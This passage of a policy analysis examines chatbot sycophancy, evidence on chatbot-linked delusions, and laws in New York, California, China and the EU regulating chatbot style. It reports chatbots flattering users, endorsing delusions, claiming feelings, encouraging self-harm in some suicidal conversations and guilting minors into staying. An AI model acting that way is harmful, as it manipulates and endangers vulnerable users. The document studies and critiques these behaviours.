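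An impartial chatbot picks one of the two pieces at random, so it misleads the user 40% of the time, and few users go badly wrong. A sycophantic chatbot that never lies picks a true piece that supports whatever opinion the user has just voiced. If that opinion is false, the chance that at least one of the two pieces supports it is

1 − (3/5)² = 0.64

The user now hears misleading evidence 64% of the time after voicing the false view. That makes the view seem more likely, so the user voices it more often and hears still more support for it. Chandra and colleagues found that forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence and warning the user about sycophancy each made these spirals less common, but neither eliminated them.

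This model includes no warmth, emphatic wording or persona. Selecting which facts to report is a matter of content, not style, and it is enough to produce a spiral. The simulation shows that a regulator could remove every suspect tone and every false statement without removing the danger, though it doesn't show that real patients became ill this way.

### Why trials miss rare disasters

Suppose 2,000 people use a chatbot in a trial and none of them comes to serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0015. By the usual 95% standard, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1 in 670. (A quick way to get this limit is to divide 3 by the number of participants.)

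Only the people who received the suspect style count toward an estimate of its harm. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, roughly 800 of the 2,028 participants would have talked to one of the two friendly versions. Even if none of those 800 suffered a disaster, the true rate of disasters could be about 1 in 270.

| True rate of a severe outcome | Expected cases among 2,000 people | Chance that the trial sees none | Cases among 100 million users |
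|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 14% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | 98% | 1,000 |

One or two cases wouldn't show whether a style causes harm, since some people become psychotic or suicidal in any month, with or without a chatbot. If a style doubled the rate of some outcome from 1 to 2 in 10,000, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

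A large provider has enough users for such an experiment, though no university could recruit that many. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) argues that an experiment on how chatbot behaviour affects delusions would be unethical. That is persuasive if the experiment makes a chatbot worse, but less so if a company has already decided to withdraw a suspect style, withdraws it from a random half of users first, and compares the two halves. The company would still need a way to learn about serious outcomes, because it doesn't see hospital records.

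### The clinical evidence on delusions

Without such an experiment, psychiatrists have had to rely on individual cases, health records and chat logs. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) reviews this literature, which includes a synthesis of 20 cases from the media and the first published clinical case of a new psychosis associated with a chatbot, in a 26-year-old woman. She relapsed when she went back to the chatbot, which is better evidence than a single episode, but she had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication.

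Other case reports have similar complications. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages over three months with a chatbot whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. When she reached hospital with delusions and hallucinations, she also had a mild fever and had gone a week without sleep. The 19-year-old in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) had been diagnosed with psychosis before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* gives another cause in its title.

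Heavy chatbot use can also be an early sign of illness. Sarma has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers during manic episodes, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. People who are becoming psychotic may likewise talk to chatbots more, including about their delusions. Alternatively, a chatbot may bring forward or worsen an episode that would have happened anyway. Sarma thinks it unlikely that a chatbot could trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but says nobody knows for sure.

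Health records give some idea of how often doctors notice a link between chatbot use and psychosis. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013%) with a psychotic disorder whose notes described chatbot use that worsened the psychosis. Of these, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among patients whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness.

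A first episode didn't usually mean the patient had been healthy, though. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before. The researchers judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18. Doctors may also ask more about recent habits when a psychosis is new, which might partly explain the link with first episodes. Although 24 of the 28 cases dated from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, many more people were using chatbots by then.

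An earlier Danish study, summarised in Aarhus University's *New research*, screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. Notes on 38 of them described possible harm from chatbots, including delusions in 11. That is about 2 delusion cases per 10,000 patients, not far from Vanderbilt's 1.3. Both studies must have missed many cases, since doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots. But neither count is a minimum for the harm chatbots cause, because some of these patients would have become just as ill without a chatbot.

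Bergson and colleagues regard their 0.013% as consistent with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But the two figures measure different things, because OpenAI's covers anyone who shows such signs, whatever the cause. Any group of several hundred million people would include many who were psychotic or manic before they started using ChatGPT.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them members of a support group. One of the 19 died by suicide. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings or was sentient. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot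 discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%.

The study has no comparison group, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so it can't show whether chatbots talk differently to people who stay well. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages counted as sycophantic, but the study's definition includes summarising what the user has just written, which good listeners also do. The romantic messages may have prolonged the conversations, or people who were already absorbed may have written more of them.

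Mehta and colleagues used nearly the same logs to study whether the chatbots drove the delusions or just echoed them. They estimated how much each message that endorsed a delusion raised the chance of another, and how fast that effect faded. Their model fitted the logs much better when it allowed influence in both directions, instead of only from users to chatbots. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted longer. The largest cumulative effect was the chatbot's on itself, since endorsing a delusion once made it more likely to do so again.

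This evidence is about timing, which can mislead. If a user hints at a delusion, the chatbot states it outright, and the user then agrees, the method might record the chatbot as the first to endorse it, although the idea came from the user. Mehta and colleagues warn against reading their findings as proof of cause. Even if the findings hold up, they don't suggest that tone is the main problem. A chatbot that keeps endorsing a delusion because it did so earlier needs to be able to correct itself, whether it sounds warm or cold.

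*DelusionEval* (2026) tests current chatbots on 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported such spirals, and finds that the chatbots still behave in ways typical of these spirals. The test measures what chatbots write but not how their replies would affect a reader. It probably also draws on many of the same people as the two log studies, so the three aren't independent evidence.

Style is only part of the proposed explanations for harm. Augustin and colleagues suggest that chatbots amplify delusions by mirroring the user's language, generating content that fits the user's personal ideas, and validating those ideas without testing them against reality. Only the mirroring is clearly a matter of style. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that sycophancy and invented facts interact with a person's existing vulnerability and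 pattern of use.

News reports often go further than the research. In its headline, *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2026) says that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm. The paper it reports on draws on existing studies to link emotional relationships with chatbots to severe outcomes, but also mentions short-term reductions in loneliness. The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the evidence can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That is correct if the standard is proof, but the case histories and logs together make it likely that chatbots worsen delusions in some people who are already becoming ill. They provide little evidence on whether a different style with the same content would have prevented this.

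### Acting before the harm is settled

Regulators who wait for proof may wait years, because a decisive trial would have to be enormous and nobody has started one. In the meantime, they could require better data. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and health authorities. This would not restrict any chatbot style, but it would expose some very private conversations to more people.

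Another option is to restrict the styles that users would miss least. In Undark, two researchers at Data & Society propose stopping chatbots from pretending to be real, suggesting meetings in person or flirting with minors. They would also treat sycophancy that reinforces a fantasy as a safety failure instead of a matter of style. Moore and colleagues would go further and stop general-purpose chatbots from expressing even friendly attachment, which many more people would notice. The open letter asks for a complete ban on companions for under-18s. Lawmakers could also make any of these rules expire on a set date unless new evidence supports it.

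Restrictions can hurt people too, though the usual argument for precaution weighs only a lost pleasure against a lost life. The Undark article concedes that for people with little access to care, a chatbot at 2 a.m. may be one of few options. It also notes that many users posted about loss and distress when OpenAI removed GPT-4o without warning. In the Danish records, 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to learn about their illness, and 38 may have come to harm.

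Suppose a warm style causes one extra crisis per 10,000 users. Removing it from a service with 100 million users would prevent 10,000 crises. But if more than one user in 10,000 had a crisis because the plainer chatbot discouraged them from asking for help, the rule would cause more crises than it prevented. A trial of 2,000 people would probably miss either effect. Case reports would also miss the crises caused by the plainer style, because a doctor is unlikely to trace a crisis to a conversation that never took place.

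## What current laws forbid chatbots to say

The first claim in Premise 4 is that a rule can name the style it restricts, and lawmakers have now tried this often enough to test it. American state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that follows data protection and AI policy. By September, 12 states had laws on companion chatbots, which three lawyers compare in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

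New York went further than any of them in restricting specific ways of speaking. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It forbids 12 "unsafe AI companion features". Some involve content, such as sexual material or the promotion of suicide, but most involve style, including claiming feelings or roles, giving opinions, flattering users and asking unprompted questions about emotions.

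### How the New York bill changed

Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill in January 2026, after developing it with the state's attorney general, Letitia James, and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. The table compares the first draft, *S. 9051*, with the second, *S. 9051--A*, and the version that became law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026).

| | First draft | Second draft | Enacted text |
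|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "my" and "me" | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Flattery | Banned if put above the user's safety | Banned | Banned |
| Personal opinions | Banned | Banned, even if the user asks | Banned, even if the user asks |
| Characters | None, real or fictional | None that are human, alive or have human emotions | Same as second draft |
| Roles | No personal or professional ones | No authority figures either | Same as second draft |
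| Who can sue | Injured people and the attorney general | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Responsible companies | Developers and operators | Developers and operators | Operators |

The pronoun ban would have been the easiest clause to enforce, because a program can search a chatbot's replies for "I" and "me". But the ban would have prohibited almost every sentence in which a chatbot mentions itself.

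The legislature dropped a clear but overly broad rule, yet it widened the vague clause on flattery. Under the first draft, an enforcer would have had to show that the chatbot put flattery above the user's safety, for instance by praising a dangerous diet. The enacted text has no such condition, so even a harmless compliment could violate it.

The bill's terminology also became narrower, but its scope changed little. Early drafts regulated any "advanced chatbot", and the enacted text regulates a "covered AI companion". Both terms mean a generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". General assistants such as ChatGPT therefore seem to fall under the law, even though they aren't sold as companions. The law exempts chatbots for customer service, and for research or technical help, but only if they can't respond on other topics. It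 also exempts systems that businesses use internally.

New York's law also affects adults. An operator may offer the forbidden features only to users whose age it has checked and whom it doesn't know to be minors, so in practice the plain style required for children is also the default for adults until they prove their age.

### Five sentences under the law

Suppose a 15-year-old in New York uses a general assistant for homework and sometimes for advice. The table shows how the first draft and the enacted text apply to five things the assistant might write.

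| Sentence | First draft | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| "That's a smart question." | Allowed, unless the praise came before safety | Possibly flattery |
| "I think you did well." | Banned for "I" and for the opinion | Probably a banned opinion |
| "How did the exam go?" | Depends on when the user mentioned the exam | Depends on when the user mentioned the exam |
| "I'm proud of you for telling me that." | Banned for the pronouns and the emotion | Probably a banned emotion |
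| "It's definitely just a pulled muscle." | Allowed | Allowed |

The law doesn't define flattery, which ordinarily means insincere or excessive praise. A court can't examine a chatbot's sincerity, so an enforcer would have to judge whether the praise was excessive. If a chatbot called a user's question smart, for example, the enforcer would have to decide how smart the question was.

A narrower rule is possible. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Concepts in AI Governance Personality vs. Personalization* (2025) quotes Anthropic's instruction to its model Claude Opus 4 never to start a reply by calling a question, idea or observation good, great, fascinating or any other positive adjective. Anyone with a transcript can check compliance without judging the question itself. But because the rule covers only the start of a reply, the chatbot could put the same compliment in its second sentence.

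"I think you did well" falls under the clause on outputs "framed as" the chatbot's personal opinions. "You got nine out of ten" gives the student much the same encouragement without an opinion. "You did well" is harder to classify, because it is a judgement that the chatbot doesn't present as its own. Many operators would probably just delete "I think".

But "I think" also signals uncertainty. "I think it's a pulled muscle" could count as a personal opinion, whereas "It's definitely just a pulled muscle" is framed as a fact and breaks none of the style clauses. The operator therefore takes a greater legal risk with the more cautious sentence. An impersonal hedge such as "it may be a pulled muscle" can avoid the problem, so the law needn't make chatbots sound more certain. Still, if developers remove "I think" without adding another hedge, users will see more of the plain assertions that people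 relied on most in Rathi and colleagues' experiment.

"How did the exam go?" probably isn't an "emotion-based" question, as "Are you nervous about the exam?" would be, because it isn't about feelings. But the law forbids a chatbot to use personal matters that the user mentioned more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session, so the wording alone doesn't show whether the question is legal. If a student brought up the exam at breakfast and is still in the same conversation at lunch, the question is fine. The next day, it could be unlawful, assuming that a school exam is a personal matter.

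*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the fourth sentence to the Future of Privacy Forum, which uses it to ask where encouragement ends and flattery begins. The clause on human emotions seems to forbid the sentence in either case, because the chatbot claims to feel pride. "Thank you for telling me" would comply with this clause and might help a child who has just admitted to being bullied nearly as much.

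Other clauses would prohibit some useful lessons. A tutoring program could not call itself the student's tutor, because that claims a professional relationship. A history app could not speak as Cleopatra, because the law forbids a chatbot to suggest that it is a human character, real or fictional. The enacted text would allow a cartoon robot with no feelings, though the first draft would not have.

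### One bad sentence or a pattern

In New York, a court can impose a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation and order an operator to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The text doesn't make clear what counts as one violation. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether a single unexpected output could make an operator liable.

The maximum penalty depends heavily on whether the violation is each message or the design that produces it. Suppose an assistant sends a million replies a day to New Yorkers whose age it hasn't checked, and one reply in 10,000 contains a stray compliment, for a total of 100 a day. If each compliment is a violation, the maximum penalty is $2.5 million a day, but if the design is the violation, there is only one violation.

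The law's wording supports both readings. It bans "design features", which suggests something the operator built in, but it covers any feature that generates a forbidden output "at any point" during an interaction. Because a language model's output is partly random, operators can make lapses rare but can't rule them out. The attorney general may well ignore isolated compliments, and a court can impose much less than the maximum penalty. That discretion would protect sensible operators in practice, but they still wouldn't know in advance what they may write.

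Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined. Levy reports that she thinks this raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Her criticism seems right for the clauses on flattery and emotional appeals, but it is much weaker for the ban on claiming to be human, which leaves little room for dispute.

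### The objections and the reasons

In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State, an employers' group, objected to a version of the bill that still banned pronouns and let individuals sue. For example, it said a shopping assistant would break the law by writing "I found three options for you". That was a good objection, and the legislature removed the pronoun ban. The enacted text also leaves enforcement to the attorney general, as the Council wanted, and no longer names developers as responsible parties.

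Several of the other objections still apply. The Council's example of a tutor telling a student "I think you did a great job on that answer" is as much of a problem under the enacted text as before. The attorney general can still add forbidden features by regulation. An operator gets no chance to fix a mistake before facing a penalty, and a chatbot that constantly reminds users it is an AI can still break the law. Schools have no exemption of their own, and the exemption for research and technical help wouldn't cover a reading tutor that can also chat about the weekend.

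The Council feared that the clause on emotional questions would cover "How can I help you today?", but that question has nothing to do with emotions. Its other example, a mental health check-in tool that asks "How are you feeling?", is stronger, though someone who opens such a tool has arguably invited the question.

The bill's supporters responded directly to the complaint that it covers too many products. In its May fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), written when the bill still referred to "advanced chatbots", Common Sense Media argued that children who start with homework and move on to personal topics are more likely to treat the answers as advice from a trusted friend. If so, a rule limited to products sold as companions would not protect these children. The fact sheet also cites evidence that a third of teenagers find conversations with AI companions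 as satisfying as those with friends. This suggests that many teenagers like companions, but it doesn't show that a compliment or an opinion from a chatbot harms them.

The sponsors' most serious argument concerned suicide. Bloomberg Government reported that Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, said lawmakers had to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. At the signing, Hochul read a letter from the mother of a 16-year-old. The reports don't name the mother, so she may have been Raine's. Whatever a court decides about such allegations, they mainly support the clause against promoting suicide. That clause concerns content, and the legislature could have passed it without the rest of the bill.

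The sponsor's memo, as Brinsa describes it, gives a better reason for the style clauses when it describes chatbots that simulate sadness to make young users feel guilty about putting them aside, so that they stay. The harm comes from the style, since "I'll be so lonely without you" contains no dangerous information. This example supports the ban on emotional appeals much better than the equally broad ban on opinions or flattery.

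### The twelve-hour limit on memory

At the signing, Hochul said chatbots could no longer "keep sensitive information" about a minor's health, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The memory clause does less for privacy than she suggested, because it restricts how chatbots use information and, as Brinsa notes, doesn't forbid an operator to store every conversation. This clause would let a company keep a child's confession for years, provided that the chatbot doesn't draw on it.

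Its other purpose is presumably to stop children from becoming attached to a chatbot that seems to know them. The trial evidence offers little support for this, since Kirk and colleagues found that memory had no detectable effect on most outcomes, though they tested only adults. Reducing sycophancy might be a better justification, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a stored profile of the user made chatbots more likely to agree with the user when they shouldn't. Neither study gives a reason to choose 12 hours, so it seems fair for the Business Council to call the limit arbitrary.

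The limit could also make chatbots less safe. Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier remark to warn the child.

The same problem could arise with suicide. Suppose a teenager tells a chatbot on Monday night that she wants to die, and on Tuesday evening asks how to find a new home for her cat. The second message is worrying only to someone who remembers the first. Read literally, the clause bars the chatbot from connecting the two. The text contains no exception for safety, though a court might allow one. By contrast, Tobey and colleagues report that operators in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon must have a procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. An operator probably couldn't recognise repeated signs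 over several days without using what the user said before.

### California's rules for operators

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, conclude that this definition is likely to include some general assistants, whatever their makers designed them for.

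Even people who worked on the rules have described them more narrowly. A committee summary in the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026) describes companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically" for emotional support, friendship or romance, but marketing is not part of the definition that Eichen and Leong quote. The definition also leaves unclear whether repeated dealings with a customer could count as a sustained relationship, a question the Future of Privacy Forum raises in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

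SB 243 barely regulates chatbot style. It requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and operators to have a protocol for suicide and self-harm. For known minors, it added a break reminder every three hours and measures against sexual content. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, a much broader law that replaces SB 243's provisions for minors. Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027.

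SB 1119 requires operators that let children use their chatbots to publish a child safety policy, submit to independent audits, and assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed version. They must also turn off long-term memory and push notifications by default. Operators can either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child.

This approach treats "That's a smart question" very differently from New York's. An operator would have to ask whether its chatbot's habit of praising children could cause serious harm, not whether the compliment was flattery. A California State Assembly analysis describes the relevant psychological harm as "severe and reasonably foreseeable" harm to "a reasonable child". A single compliment doesn't meet that standard, but months of praise for a teenager's plan to stop eating might.

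California's approach therefore suits harms that build up over many individually harmless messages. But operators still have to work out how much praise is too much, which is the hardest question. The reasonable-child standard also fits premise 3 badly. If a style is harmless to most children but harms a few who have an illness or a difficult home, an operator could argue that it would not harm a reasonable child.

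Brinsa points out that California's law generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, so a company can defend itself by showing the steps it took. New York's law offers no such defence. California's rule is therefore easier for a careful company to meet, even if its chatbot occasionally behaves harmfully. It could also let a company with a manipulative chatbot pass an audit because its paperwork is good, unless the auditors read conversations.

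### What a chatbot could say, and one thing it mustn't

Connecticut's law takes effect in 2027. According to Tobey and colleagues, it forbids companies to offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. One of these is offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

A law that forbids what a chatbot is capable of saying is hard to comply with, because most language models can produce almost any sentence with enough coaxing. Even a chatbot that has never given a child therapy is probably capable of it. Compliance therefore depends almost entirely on what is reasonably foreseeable. A company that tests little may claim that its chatbot's lapses surprised it, but one that tests thoroughly will find lapses that it can no longer call unforeseeable. Courts usually deal with this by asking what a sensible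 company would have foreseen, but they must then still decide case by case which styles are forbidden.

Washington's law contains the clearest rule of this kind. From 2027, providers must prevent companion chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, including adults. The sentence "I'm a real person, I promise" breaks this rule, and no one needs to judge how warm or persuasive it is. Several other states have the same rule for minors only.

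The word "expressly" also limits Washington's rule on human identity. "I hardly slept last night because I was thinking about you" implies that the speaker has a body and sleeps, but it doesn't state that the speaker is human. The people who grew attached to the friendly models in Kirk and colleagues' trial knew that they were talking to an AI. A chatbot could keep nearly all of those models' friendly style and still obey the rule.

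### Posing as a professional

Several of the 12 companion chatbot laws forbid providers to let a chatbot present itself as a mental health professional or as able to provide licensed mental health care. Colorado's law also covers claims to be another type of health care provider, a dietitian or an attorney. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight further state laws that deal only with mental health chatbots, beginning with those of Nevada, Utah and Illinois.

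Whether a law covers Dr Rosa, the invented doctor who gave advice about painkillers, depends on its scope. Colorado's law would apply to her because it covers health care providers in general. A law limited to mental health might not, because her advice was about back pain. In New York, S9051B would forbid her to claim a professional relationship with a child or with an adult whose age the operator hadn't checked, but it would still allow verified adults to talk to her.

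In February 2026, a New York Senate committee also approved S7263, a bill that covers all users and targets chatbots that impersonate certain licensed professionals (New York State Senate, *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*, 2026). The bill would make companies liable for the damage such a chatbot causes.

These laws have little experimental support and rest mainly on the fact that a chatbot's claim to hold a licence is false. That is enough to justify a narrow rule, since a chatbot loses nothing useful without the claim. But a chatbot called Dr Rosa would comply if it dropped the title and gave the same advice in the same confident tone.

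### China's ban on excessive catering

China regulates some styles by their effect on the user. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other bodies published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services in April 2026, and they have been in force since 15 July. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, sets out the obligations article by article.

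The measures apply to services that simulate a person's traits, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Providers may not excessively cater to users of any age, make them emotionally dependent or addicted, or damage their relationships with other people. They also may not emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, or design a service to replace real social contact.

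In English, at least, the first of these bans can be read in two ways. If catering to users, making them dependent and damaging their relationships are three separate offences, a chatbot that only flatters people too much breaks the rule. If all three must occur together, flattery is forbidden only when it also makes people dependent and damages their relationships. The second reading would tie the ban to actual harm, but a regulator would have to show what caused the dependency, which is difficult.

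Some of the other rules are much more concrete. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. It is usually obvious whether a chatbot is playing someone's girlfriend. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. That rule covers the chatbots in the New York memo that try to stop users from leaving, and it doesn't require anyone to define an emotional appeal.

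The measures also protect elderly people, whom the American laws described here mostly treat like other adults. Providers must give elderly users guidance on healthy use and display prominent warnings. If a user of any age shows signs of excessive dependence, the service must display reminders that the content comes from AI.

The measures exclude customer service, question-answering tools, work assistants, education and scientific research, provided they don't involve ongoing emotional interaction. This exclusion would spare the homework helpers that New York's business groups are worried about. It could also leave the many people who use an ordinary assistant for company unprotected. A provider might lose the exclusion if users began confiding in its study tool, but the provider would first have to notice the change.

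The same article that forbids excessive catering also forbids content that incites subversion or violates "socialist core values". Another government could copy the wording on dependency without these content bans, but they make the Chinese measures a poor example of a rule about style alone. The fines are small, at up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation endangers life or health and has harmful consequences. The authorities' power to stop a service probably matters more, and so does the requirement that providers submit a safety assessment before launch and again at a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

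### The European Union's AI Act

European law has no list of forbidden phrases. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use techniques people aren't conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to distort their behaviour. The technique must impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that pleads with a lonely user not to leave might meet the first condition, but the others would be difficult to prove.

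A second ban in Article 5 protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same requirement of significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 don't count loneliness as such a situation, because anyone can be lonely. Exploiting loneliness could still fall under the ban on manipulation.

Article 50 of the Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this disclosure rule. The Dr Rosa chatbot could comply by saying it is an AI and keep the same warm, certain tone.

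The EU AI Act's penalties are far higher than New York's or China's. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for violating Article 5, and €15 million or 3% for violating Article 50, whichever is higher for a large company. But Article 5's conditions are so strict that it will probably apply only to extreme cases, and Article 50 doesn't regulate tone.

### Certainty without a rule

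All these laws deal with claimed identities or roles, and most deal with attachment. How certain an answer sounds is almost entirely unregulated.

| Law | Claimed identity or role | Warmth and attachment | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, S9051B | Human, professional or authority figure | Claimed emotions, flattery, emotional appeals | No rule |
| California, SB 243 and SB 1119 | Disclosure that it is an AI | Risk assessment, defaults, audits | Only if the operator's own assessment raises it |
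| Washington | No express claim to be human | Measures against manipulating minors | No rule |
| China | Disclosure; no partners or relatives for minors | No excessive catering or induced dependence | No rule; question-answering tools excluded |
| European Union, Articles 5 and 50 | Disclosure that it is an AI | Only harmful manipulation | Only if deceptive and significantly harmful |

Tobey and colleagues sort the duties in the 12 state laws into disclosure, protection of minors, crisis response and limits on professional claims. None of these duties covers how confident a chatbot sounds or whether its confidence matches its accuracy. New York's clause on authority figures comes closest. It bars a chatbot from implying that it is, for example, a child's teacher, but doesn't stop it from stating false information with complete confidence.

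Another of Gonzalez's bills, S934A, is more relevant. It would require generative AI systems to display a warning that their outputs may be inaccurate, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. But a constant warning, like a hedge on every answer, doesn't help anyone identify which answers are wrong. S5668, also among her bills, would make companies liable when misleading or incorrect information causes financial loss or other demonstrable harm, so it regulates content rather than style.

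Legislators may have left confident wording unregulated because the known tragedies involve companion chatbots. Confident wording is also harder to write a law about. A law can forbid a chatbot to say "I am a licensed doctor" because that is always false, but "This is definitely safe" is good advice when it is true and the chatbot has reason to be sure. A rule would have to forbid confidence that doesn't match accuracy, and no one can tell from a single reply whether a chatbot that sounds 95% sure is right 95% of the time.

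## Whether style can be measured and controlled

Premise 4 also requires that someone can check whether a chatbot complies. This is easy if the rule bans the word "I" or false claims to hold a medical licence. Flattery, empathy and excessive certainty are harder to check, because two careful readers can disagree about the same reply. Even when they agree, the chatbot's style may be different fifty messages later.

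### How a test of style works

A tester defines some behaviours, writes messages likely to bring them out, collects the chatbot's replies over several turns, and has people or another language model score them. Someone then has to decide how many violations to allow.

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnthroBench, a test for 14 human-like behaviours, such as claiming a body or a childhood, expressing empathy, and validating the user's feelings. The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, including "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and adapted each to eight situations, such as planning a trip or recovering from burnout, which made 960 conversations per chatbot. One language model played the user for five turns. Three others labelled each reply, and a behaviour counted as present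 if two of the three detected it. The researchers used a word count to identify first-person pronouns.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the chatbot's first reply. A test that stops after one reply would therefore miss many of these first appearances.

For *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.2 million public conversations between real users and ChatGPT for openings that led a chatbot to break one of nine rules, and had language models write similar openings. The rules resemble New York's and include bans on flattery, claimed emotions, invented personal details and tactics that prolong a conversation. The finished test has 969 openings and 3,147 checks, each for whether a reply breaks a particular rule. Because the researchers chose openings that provoke violations, the results don't show how often chatbots break these rules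 in ordinary use.

Huang and colleagues set no pass mark. If a regulator allowed violations on up to 20% of checks, xAI's Grok-4.7 (13.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (19.2%) would pass, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (28.6%) would fail. On a second set of conversations with two to five turns, the violation rates were 20.1% for Grok-4.7 and 24.0% for GPT-6 Astra, so both would fail. The rates rose partly because each check in the second set covers several replies. A regulator setting a pass mark would therefore also need to specify the length of the conversations.

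A low average can also hide a serious failing. In 53.1% of checks where users showed signs of treating Grok-4.7 as a real person, it failed to say that it was an AI. A regulator would need a separate limit for each behaviour.

Individual verdicts are also unstable. When Huang and colleagues reworded some of the messages without changing their meaning, 71 of 324 verdicts (21.9%) changed. The overall violation rate barely moved, because 35 violations appeared and 36 disappeared. Some of these changes may reflect randomness in the model's replies more than the new wording, but that would be just as much of a problem for an enforcer.

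### How well raters agree

Raters can agree often by luck, especially when violations are rare. Researchers correct for this with a number called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. Suppose two raters read the same 100 replies and each marks ten as flattery, but only five replies are marked by both. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither marked, which is 90% agreement. Two people who each marked ten replies at random would agree on 82% on average, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

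Although the two raters agree on 90% of the replies, each rejects half of those the other flags as flattering. If New York's maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation applied to each flattering reply separately, the 10 replies on either rater's list would support a penalty of $250,000, but both raters flagged only five of them, which would support $125,000.

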